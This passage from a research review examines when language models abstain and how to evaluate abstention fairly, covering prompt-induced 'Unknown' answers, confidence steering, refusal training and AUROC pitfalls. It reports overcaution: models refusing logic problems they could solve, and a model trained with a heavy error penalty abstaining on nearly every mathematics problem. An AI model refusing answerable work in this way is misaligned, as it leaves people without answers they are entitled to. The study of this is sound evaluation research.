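Offering the option "Unknown" made DeepSeek-V4-Flash refuse many logic problems it could solve. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* found the same pattern in two other models. The logic problems (FLD and FOLIO) ask whether a statement is true or false, and questions in the other sets have four options. Each cell gives the accuracy without and with "Unknown" as an added option, and the share of questions on which the model chose "Unknown".

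| Task | GPT-5.4-nano | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| FLD (logic) | 61.9% → 23.2% (69.4% "Unknown") | 76.5% → 54.1% (38.6%) |
| FOLIO (logic) | 84.2% → 72.0% (22.2%) | 88.0% → 79.2% (15.4%) |
| LogiQA (reasoning) | 50.6% → 50.2% (5.6%) | 69.7% → 68.1% (7.4%) |
| MedQA (medicine) | 82.8% → 79.9% (2.5%) | 97.1% → 94.3% (1.0%) |
| MMLU (mixed subjects) | 76.1% → 75.5% (2.4%) | 90.1% → 90.1% (1.8%) |
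| ARC (science) | 93.8% → 94.0% (1.0%) | 98.8% → 98.0% (0.2%) |

The wording of the third option hardly mattered. The effects of "Indeterminate" and "I don't know" did not differ significantly, and even the unrelated words "Triangular" and "Cerulean" changed the refusal rate by at most 6.2 percentage points. One model's response described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty, so models seem to treat any third option as a way to decline. Relabelling the options A, B and C also made little difference.

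The researchers then forced answers by asking the refused questions again without the option to refuse. The models got about 66% right, compared with 79% for all the logic problems. The researchers conclude that the models could answer these questions but declined to. But a blind guess on a true-or-false question is right half the time, so a model that knew the answers to 32% of the refused questions and guessed the rest would also score 66%. Forced answers are therefore much more informative for open questions, where lucky guesses are rare.

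The models refused too often, but not at random. On FLD, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right on 92% of the problems it answered. If the extra option changed only which questions it refused, its accuracy figures imply a Refusal Index of about 0.6, higher than that of any model on SimpleQA. The same estimate gives about 0.5 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 0.3 for GPT-5.4-nano. These values may be too high, because the accuracy figures imply that the models would have answered 55% to 60% of the refused questions correctly, not 66%. With 66%, DeepSeek's index would be about 0.4. The option mainly made the models more willing to refuse, and they kept much of their ability to separate questions they would get right from those they would get wrong.

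An instruction can have an even larger effect on open questions. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models under a stated scoring rule with a threshold of 75%. Adding a line to the prompt that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average refusal rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the refusal rate by only 0.8 percentage points.

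Moon also collected answers under a prompt that told the models never to abstain, and used them to compare the models' refusals with the P(True) score. For every 100 questions refused under the scoring rule, the refusals discarded about 7 more correct answers than rejecting the same number of questions by P(True) would have (95% interval 1 to 12). The refusals did slightly better than P(IK), which asks the model beforehand whether it knows the answer, but that difference could be due to chance. Moon warns that these comparisons are fragile, because they changed with the model version, the grader, and the treatment of questions that got different answers under the two prompts.

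### Confidence as a cause of refusals

Prompts affect how often a model refuses, but its confidence could still influence which questions it refuses. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, collecting forced answers first, the reverse of the Refusal Index's order. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 four-option SimpleQA questions and recorded the probability of the option it chose. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option to abstain.

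Confidence in the forced answer predicted abstention better than the difficulty of the question, its topic or the availability of relevant documents. A rise of 0.1 in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. But the relationship was loose, as the statistical model based on confidence had a pseudo-R² of only 0.106, where 1 is a perfect fit.

Judging by the totals, GPT-4o's abstentions had little to do with its errors. It got 63.7% of questions right when forced to answer. When it could abstain, it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and abstained on 56.6%. If the answers it still gave were the same as before, about 40% of the abstentions replaced an error, compared with 36% for random abstentions. These figures imply a Refusal Index of only about 0.15, though the estimate is rough because the model's preferred answer changed on 18% of questions.

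The probability GPT-4o gave its chosen option was a much better signal than its abstentions, with an AUROC of 0.90 on a separate set of questions. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with equal variance, rejecting the 56.6% of answers with the lowest probability would have made about 94% of the remaining answers right, compared with the 69% that GPT-4o achieved by abstaining.

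Part of the explanation may be that the models also relied on the confidence they stated in words. Kumaran and colleagues found that this stated confidence predicted abstention in all four models they analysed, even after accounting for token probability, although it was worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones. The prompt also falsely warned that some questions might have no correct option, so GPT-4o may have abstained because it doubted that a question had one.

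To test whether confidence affects abstention, the researchers changed the activations of Gemma 3 27B while it answered. They computed a direction from the difference between high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted it. The abstention rate was 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. A mediation analysis attributed 67% of the effect to a shift of confidence from abstaining to the real answers, and 26% to a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision.

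This is good evidence that something inside the model controls abstention, but weaker evidence that the controlling factor is the model's confidence in its answer. The researchers defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, so a direction computed from that gap may partly represent willingness to answer. The mediation analysis has the same problem, because its measure of confidence includes the probability of the abstain option, which largely determines whether the model abstains.

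Steering had little effect on accuracy, and it changed how many questions Gemma refused far more than it improved the selection of which to refuse. Gemma got 59.2% of the questions it answered right at the lowest coverage and 53.7% at the highest. These figures imply that it got about 51% of the additional questions right, so the questions it had previously refused were only slightly harder than those it had answered.

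### What training changes

Training a model to refuse can change its answers as well as its refusals. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* separates the two effects by using the model's answers before training in place of forced answers:

errors left = errors before training − net number of answers corrected − errors withheld

In the 60/40 example, a model that refuses 20 questions, 14 of which it would have got wrong, has 26 errors left among 80 answers, a selective risk of 32.5%. If training also corrects 8 more answers than it makes wrong, 18 errors are left and the risk is 22.5%. A reader who saw only the two risks might think the second model was better at refusing.

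The paper applies this test to TruthRL, a training method that gives one point for a correct answer, none for a refusal and minus one for an error. It compares the trained model with the original model. To match the number of refusals, the evaluator rejects the original model's answers with the lowest confidence scores. The results are averages over three models and three sets of factual questions.

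| | Withheld questions the original model got wrong |
|---|---|
| TruthRL | 84.3% |
| Rejection by token probability | 59.5% |
| Rejection by semantic entropy | 84.6% |

TruthRL was no better than semantic entropy at choosing which answers to withhold, but it had a lower selective risk (26.9% against 31.3%) because training had corrected some of the answers. The percentages in the table are comparable because each method withheld answers to the same share of the same questions. They would not be comparable across datasets, because random refusals score higher where the original model makes more errors.

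Changing the reward for refusal during training gave little control over how often the models refused. The researchers retrained TruthRL with this reward set to −0.5, 0 and 0.5, and coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset.

A large penalty for errors can make a model refuse even questions it would probably get right. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) measured how often a small model solved each problem in eight attempts, then trained it on school mathematics with different penalties for errors. With a moderate penalty, the trained model abstained on 11% of the problems it had solved at most five times and on 1% of the rest, so it refused mostly on problems it was less likely to solve. With a penalty about three times as large, it abstained on at least 99% of problems, including every one it had solved in all eight attempts.

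Refusals can also concentrate in one category of questions. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) found that a model trained with a language model as its judge may stop answering a whole category after the judge rejects as few as twelve answers. The model still gave the answers when it was prevented from refusing. The overall accuracy and refusal rate would not show this loss, so the paper recommends counting refusals separately for each category.

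### Questions with no right answer

Forced answers can't show whether a refusal was justified if the question has no right answer. "Why did Napoleon move to Brazil?" rests on a false premise, so any reason the model is forced to give will be an error. Refusing to answer shows that the model can recognise a bad question, but it may still be unable to recognise gaps in its own knowledge.

Pooling answerable and unanswerable questions can therefore badly distort the Refusal Index. A hypothetical test has 100 answerable questions, of which a model would get 60 right, and 100 questions with no right answer.

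| Answerable questions refused | Unanswerable questions refused | Index, answerable only | Index, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 at random | 90 | 0 | 0.68 |
| 14 it would have got wrong, 6 right | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

The pooled index is excellent for a model that refuses answerable questions at random and 0 for a model that knows its limits. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* pooled questions in this way for two of its datasets, mixing each equally with Wikipedia questions because the index can't be computed without some right answers. The average index over five models was 0.48 for the Wikipedia questions alone, 0.32 when the added questions came with a text that lacked the answer, and 0.24 when they came with contradictory texts. The index may have dropped because the models rarely refused the added questions, and the drop doesn't show that they became worse at judging their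 own knowledge.

In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) measured the two abilities separately in five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. There were two test sets: SelfAware, which contains answerable and unanswerable questions, and CREPE, which contains real questions from Reddit, some of which rest on a false premise. Wagner trained simple classifiers on the models' token probabilities and on their activations. The table gives the range of AUROC across the five models. The last row is for a classifier that used only the words of the question.

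| Input to the classifier | Right or wrong answer (SelfAware) | Answerable or not (SelfAware) | Sound or false premise (CREPE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.64–0.84 | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Activations | 0.59–0.88 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.73 |
| Words of the question | not applicable | 0.87 | 0.59 |

Token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well but hardly detected unanswerable questions. On CREPE they were close to chance, so the models gave their answers about as much probability when a question had a false premise as when it was sound. A threshold on token probability would let most of the answers to false-premise questions through.

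The near-perfect results for activations on SelfAware are misleading. The unanswerable questions in that set differ in subject and vocabulary from the answerable ones, so a classifier can do well without any information about the model. CREPE's questions all come from the same forum, so the lower values there better indicate what can be learned from activations.

A model prompted to check premises challenged sound and false ones alike, and Wagner reports 57% false challenges. Using the prompt only on questions that the activation classifier flagged as likely to contain a false premise tripled the share of challenges that were justified.

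Wagner therefore proposes two thresholds, one for whether the question is answerable and one for whether the answer is likely to be right, each with its own limit on errors. The limits were 15% for answering unanswerable questions and a lenient 50% for wrong answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, the two thresholds met both limits and kept 75% of the correct answers, compared with 31% for a single threshold on answer confidence.

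The distinction also matters for the logic problems with an "Unknown" option. When *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* asked the models why they had chosen "Unknown", they attributed 94.6% to 100% of these refusals to the problem being unanswerable, not to their own inability. All of the problems had an answer, so by their account the models had misjudged the problems. A test of whether models know their own limits would record the same responses as poor self-knowledge.

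## Evaluation designs that compare methods on equal terms

A system's AUROC can improve because its confidence score got better, because it refused more questions or answered different ones, or because the grading suited its style of answer. To tell these causes apart, an evaluator has to hold some of them fixed while varying the others.

### One set of answers for every score

The simplest precaution is to generate one answer per question, grade it once, and use every score to rank the same answers. Accuracy, refusals and grades are then identical, so any difference in AUROC comes from the scores. Terven and colleagues used this design in October 2026 for the comparison described earlier, in which a trained scorer ranked answers better than the model's own P(True) score.

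A fixed set also helps identify the source of a gain. The trained scorer had learned from 8,000 graded answers that P(True) did not use. Terven and colleagues therefore trained a logistic regression on the same grades, but allowed it only to rescale P(True). Its AUROC stayed at 0.779 on trivia because rescaling didn't change the order of the answers. So the grades alone did not produce the gain, and the scorer must have learned something new about the questions and answers.

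The better ranking did not make the system useful on every dataset. Terven and colleagues also computed penalised scores at confidence thresholds of 65% and 85%, which correspond to penalties of about 1.9 and 5.7 for a wrong answer. Both filters scored above zero on trivia and below zero on NQ-Open, where refusing every question would have scored higher.

This design can't test a method that changes the answers, such as training a model to refuse. Terven and colleagues used four such training methods, so they had to compare the results by coverage, error rate and penalised score. The fixed set also leaves out questions the answering model refused, unless the evaluator forces it to answer them in a second run.

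### Equal coverage and the rest of the curve

When two systems give different answers, an evaluator can compare their error rates at the same coverage. If one model refuses 20% of questions and another answers them all, the evaluator rejects the second model's least confident 20% of answers and compares the error rates on the answers that remain. The table applies this method to the invented model with 60 correct answers, 20 easy errors and 20 confident errors, and each cell gives the error rate among the answers kept.

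| Questions refused | 80% coverage | 60% coverage | 40% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 20 at random | 40% | 25% | 25% |
| The 20 easy errors | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| The 20 confident errors | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 it would have got right | 50% | 33% | 33% |

Comparing systems at one level of coverage can mislead, so a paper should show the whole curve up to the coverage that the more cautious system reaches. For example, the model that refuses its confident errors looks no better at 80% coverage than the model that refuses nothing, but at 60% the first model makes no errors. Random refusals do harm at 80% but not at 60%, because the operator discards the easy errors anyway at that level.

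Terven and colleagues' results include one comparison at nearly equal coverage. At the 65% threshold, the P(True) filter kept 40% of trivia questions, and 23.0% of those answers were wrong. The trained scorer kept about 41%, with 16.2% wrong. Coverage was less equal on NQ-Open, where the P(True) filter kept 21.2% of questions with 63.2% wrong, and the trained scorer kept 14.7% with 45.7% wrong. Some of the trained scorer's lower error rate on NQ-Open may come from answering fewer questions.

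Averaging over thresholds can hide such differences. Terven and colleagues report that the trained scorer raised mean coverage on trivia from 20.2% to 30.9%, but nearly all of the increase came from the 85% threshold, where the P(True) filter released only two answers.

A looser rule is to require a minimum coverage, such as the 90% that Guo and colleagues require for their AUROC comparisons. This requires no extra work and prevents a strategy from ranking first by answering only a few easy cases, but two strategies at 90% may still skip different items. The rule also works better for detectors that rarely abstain than for factual tests. GPT-5-mini refused 63% of SimpleQA questions when the prompt stated no scoring rule, so a 90% minimum would have excluded it.

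Comparing methods at equal coverage, where each answers the same share of questions, shows how good the remaining answers are, but not whether their quality is due to the model's refusals or its confidence score.

### Controls that need no new answers

An evaluator can estimate the refusal artefact by replacing parts of the system with uninformative substitutes. The table uses the earlier invented model, with 60 correct answers, 40 wrong ones and an AUROC of 0.70, and the new version that refuses 20% of questions at random. Refusals count as errors and are placed at the bottom of the ranking.

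| What the evaluator ranks | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Old version, no refusals | 0.70 |
| New version | 0.82 |
| Old version with 20% of its answers replaced by refusals at random | 0.82 |
| New version, scores shuffled among the answers | 0.69 |
| Refusal flag alone | 0.69 |
| New version, scores shuffled among all responses | 0.50 |

The random-refusal control also gains 0.12, so the gain is not evidence that the new version chose its refusals well. The refusal flag alone does almost as well as the real confidence score did before any refusals, and so do confidence scores shuffled among the answers.

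Shuffling the scores across all responses should bring AUROC down to about 0.50. If it doesn't, something other than the scores is leaking into the result. When Guo and colleagues measure how extra context affects their detector, they consider only strategies whose AUROC falls to chance once they shuffle the detector's answers across items.

The number of errors that random refusals replace varies from draw to draw, so the control should be reported as a range. If a model would get 40 of 100 questions wrong and refuses 20 at random, the refusals replace 8 errors on average, and between 4 and 12 in about 95% of draws. With 200 refusals among 1,000 questions and the same error rate, the average is 80 and the range is 68 to 92. A test of 100 questions therefore can't show much about how well a model chose its 20 refusals.

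Beating random refusals is also a low standard. A stricter control rejects the same number of answers using an existing confidence score, and Moon's comparison with P(True) shows that real refusals can fail to beat it. Both controls require answers to every question, either from a version of the model that never refuses or from a separate pass in which the model is forced to answer.

A method can also gain an unfair advantage if its developers try many versions and report the best. Guo and colleagues had 15 to 40 strategies for each benchmark, so they chose the best one on half of the items and scored it on the other half. With that precaution, the AUROC for questions tailored to each failure was on average only 0.006 higher than for a generic question, and the 95% interval for the difference included zero. The same precaution makes sense for confidence thresholds and refusal prompts.

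### Answers to the same question

AUROC usually compares a correct answer to one question with a wrong answer to another. A score can put many of these pairs in the right order just by being lower for hard questions. Suppose half of the questions are easy, and a model gets them right in nine samples out of ten, while the other half are hard, and it gets them right in one out of ten. A score that assigns 1 to every answer to an easy question and 0 to every answer to a hard one doesn't separate right from wrong answers to the same question. Yet in 81% of pairs, the correct answer belongs to an easy question and the wrong one to a hard question. Another 18% of pairs are ties, which count as half, so AUROC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90.

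Within-question AUROC counts only pairs of answers to the same question, and ties again count one half. The score in this example gets 0.50. Semantic entropy also gets 0.50, whatever its ordinary AUROC, because it assigns the same value to every answer to a question.

Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026), in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-Rank Multilinear Decomposition*, measured both kinds of AUROC for three detectors trained on activations, including their own, LOTUS. They drew ten responses per question from Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each cell in the table gives the ordinary AUROC first, then the within-question AUROC. TyDiQA-GP supplies a passage containing the answer with each question.

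| Detector | Qwen, TruthfulQA | Llama, TruthfulQA | Qwen, TyDiQA-GP | Llama, TyDiQA-GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | 0.775 → 0.678 | 0.796 → 0.678 | 0.799 → 0.827 | 0.750 → 0.759 |
| ACT-ViT | 0.854 → 0.785 | 0.891 → 0.835 | 0.828 → 0.819 | 0.794 → 0.805 |
| LOTUS | 0.878 → 0.821 | 0.892 → 0.827 | 0.879 → 0.881 | 0.825 → 0.813 |

On TruthfulQA, every detector's AUROC is 0.06 to 0.12 lower when computed within questions, and HARP's drops the most. TyDiQA-GP shows no consistent drop, so how much question difficulty inflates AUROC depends on the dataset. Part of the drop on TruthfulQA may also arise because the two versions cover different questions. The ordinary AUROC includes questions that the model never answered correctly, while the within-question version excludes them because they have no correct answer to pair with an incorrect one.

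Sharma and colleagues found that how earlier studies divided their data had a larger effect. HARP's released code assigns individual responses to training or testing, so about 94% of questions have responses in both. On Qwen's answers to NQ-Open, HARP had an AUROC of 0.810 under this division and 0.677 when the test contained no questions from its training data, apparently because the detector had learned to recognise particular questions.

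Within-question AUROC takes a lot of work, since it needs several graded answers per question, and it can be imprecise. Sharma and colleagues had about 900 to 2,100 usable pairs per run, and HARP's result for Llama on TruthfulQA had a standard deviation of 0.08. The metric also leaves out every self-consistent error, the kind of confident error that common scores are worst at detecting. If all ten answers to a question are identical and wrong, there is no correct answer to pair them with.

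Ordinary AUROC is the right test when an operator sees one answer per question and must decide which answers to pass on, because even a score that only identifies hard questions can help with that decision. Within-question AUROC is the better test of whether a detector can identify a false answer or pick the best of several samples.

### Checking the labels

All these designs depend on grades that may be wrong. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) shows that if each grade has the same chance p of being wrong, AUROC becomes AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p. The formula is exact when half of the answers are correct. With p = 0.1, scores of 0.80 and 0.70 become 0.74 and 0.66, so the gap shrinks but the order stays the same. But the order can change if the mistakes depend on some property of the answers that also affects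 the confidence score.

Answer length is the best-documented property that affects both the correctness grade and the uncertainty score. ROUGE-L, the word-overlap measure in many older papers, combines the share of the reference found in the answer with the share of the answer that matches the reference. If the reference is "Paris", an n-word answer that contains "Paris" scores 2/(n + 1). "The capital of France is Paris" has six words and scores 0.29, so it is marked wrong at the usual threshold of 0.3. Total token probability also falls as answers get longer, so the evaluation counts its low confidence in these mislabelled correct answers as a success.

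Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, tested eight uncertainty methods on four models and four datasets, using seven ways of grading answers. The ranking of the uncertainty methods changed with the grading method. Confidence based on total token probability tended to fall as answer length increased (a rank correlation of −0.9), and so did ROUGE-L grades at a threshold of 0.3 (−0.6). Grades from a language model acting as judge had almost no correlation with length. Length used as an uncertainty score was competitive under the word-overlap grades but came last under the judge's grades.

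Four people also graded 450 answers for this study. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement, the language-model judge's agreement with their grades was 0.80 to 0.85. ROUGE-L's agreement was about 0.2 with a threshold of 0.3 and 0 with a threshold of 0.5.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports similar problems with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on three question sets. For Mistral on NQ-Open, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.852 with ROUGE-L grades and 0.584 with grades from GPT-4o-mini. The paper calls this a 45.9% drop, but it divides by the lower value. Dividing by the higher value, as is usual, gives 31%. Semantic entropy fell less, from 0.836 to 0.729. Some scores rose with GPT-4o-mini's grades, such as semantic entropy for Llama on trivia, which went from 0.769 to 0.832.

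Length still mattered with the judge in that study because wrong answers tended to be longer. When the prompt included worked examples, the length of Mistral's answer alone had a mean AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.635 for perplexity. In a separate test, repeating the content of Mistral's NQ-Open answers four more times raised an AUROC from 0.852 to 0.964 without adding any information.

Refusals can make length a hidden cue to errors even if the judge is perfect. "I don't know" is much shorter than most answers in full sentences. If refusals count as errors, a trained detector can learn that very short responses are errors. It would then rank every refusal correctly without any information about whether the other answers are true. A detector that learned only this would get the same AUROC as the refusal flag alone.

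This argument about refusals is an inference, because neither study measured how refusals affect its length results. *The Illusion of Progress* did count refusals as hallucinations. An evaluator can check the argument by reporting the AUROC of length alone, once with refusals and once without. If removing the refusals lowers the AUROC of both length and the trained detector, the detector may have relied on length to find them.

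Researchers can also make a method look better by their choice of grader. Ielanskyi and colleagues looked for the grading rule that most favoured each of 14 uncertainty measures. Perplexity ranked in the top three in 12.5% of cases under a reference grade averaged over several judges, and in 44% under its most favourable rule. For answer length, the share rose from 31% to 56%. The researchers recommend computing AUROC separately with several judge models and prompts, then averaging the results. Using four judges roughly halved the standard deviation of the estimate, as expected if their errors were independent, but averaging won't remove a bias that all the judges share.

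People still need to read some of the answers. Terven and colleagues reviewed 150 responses and judged that exact matching had wrongly marked 40 of them as errors. They chose the sample to cover different kinds of response, so this is not an error rate for the whole test. Correcting these grades only reduced the trained scorer's advantage on trivia from 0.0183 to 0.0180 points per question. Confident errors are a good place to start. Guo and colleagues examined cases where their detector confidently disagreed with the label, and found defects that changed the labels in three benchmarks.

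### An audit of two invented systems

Suppose system A is asked 1,000 questions, answers all of them, and gets 600 right. System B is the same model with a more cautious prompt and a revised confidence score. It refuses 200 of the questions, but when forced to answer them, it gives the same answers as A. Each system's confidence score has three levels, and answers at the same level tie.

| Confidence | A, right | A, wrong | B, right | B, wrong |
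|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 96 | 4 | 88 | 12 |
| Middle | 350 | 150 | 278 | 112 |
| Low | 154 | 246 | 124 | 186 |
| Refused, by forced answer | 0 | 0 | 110 | 90 |

The revised score moves 16 answers, eight right and eight wrong, from the middle level to the top. All of B's other answers have the same confidence as under A.

A paired bootstrap shows how much the differences between A and B might depend on which questions were chosen. The evaluator draws 1,000 questions with replacement, keeps both systems' results for each one, and recomputes the difference. The evaluator repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the differences as the interval. Terven and colleagues used 10,000 repetitions and also resampled their training runs. The intervals below come from a standard large-sample approximation to the bootstrap. For the most confident tenth, the boundary of the top level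 stays fixed.

| Measure | A | B | B minus A (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, wrong, refused | 600, 400, 0 | 490, 310, 200 | |
| AUROC, refusals as errors | 0.706 | 0.815 | 0.108 (0.089 to 0.127) |
| AUROC, answered only | 0.706 | 0.695 | −0.011 (−0.027 to 0.005) |
| AUROC, forced-answer labels | 0.706 | 0.644 | −0.062 (−0.089 to −0.035) |
| Error rate, most confident tenth | 4% | 12% | 8 points (3 to 13) |
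| Penalised score per question, L = 1 | 0.20 | 0.18 | −0.02 (−0.05 to 0.01) |
| Penalised score per question, L = 3 | −0.60 | −0.44 | 0.16 (0.10 to 0.22) |

The two systems give the same result on most questions, so the interval at L = 1 would be about three times as wide without pairing.

B scores much higher than A on the AUROC that counts refusals as errors, and the interval for the difference is far from zero. But replacing 200 randomly chosen answers from A with refusals would raise A's AUROC to 0.82, slightly above B's 0.815. A narrow interval does not protect against the refusal artefact, because every resample contains it.

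To find out whether B's confidence score is better than A's, the evaluator should compare the two scores on the 800 answers both systems gave. A's score has an AUROC of 0.701 on those answers and B's has 0.695, and the interval for the difference (B minus A) is −0.013 to 0.001. There is no sign that B's revised score is an improvement.

Forcing B to answer the questions it refused shows whether it tends to refuse those it would get wrong. It would have got 45% of the refused questions wrong, compared with 40% of all questions. The interval for that difference runs from −1 to 11 percentage points, so the refusals may be no better than random. The AUROC falls when the labels come from forced answers, because the bottom of B's ranking includes 110 answers that would have been correct.

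The error rate in the most confident tenth matters to an operator who wants to automate only the safest 100 answers. B makes three times as many errors there, a difference that barely affects the answered-only AUROC. But the whole difference comes from eight questions, so the evaluator should read those answers and their reference answers before drawing a conclusion.

The penalised scores are the ones to use when choosing which system to deploy. The two systems tie at a penalty of about 1.2, and B is better above that. At L = 3, random refusals would have produced 0.12 of B's 0.16-point gain, and the interval for the remaining 0.04 runs from −0.01 to 0.09. Both systems score below zero at L = 3, so refusing every question would score higher than either.
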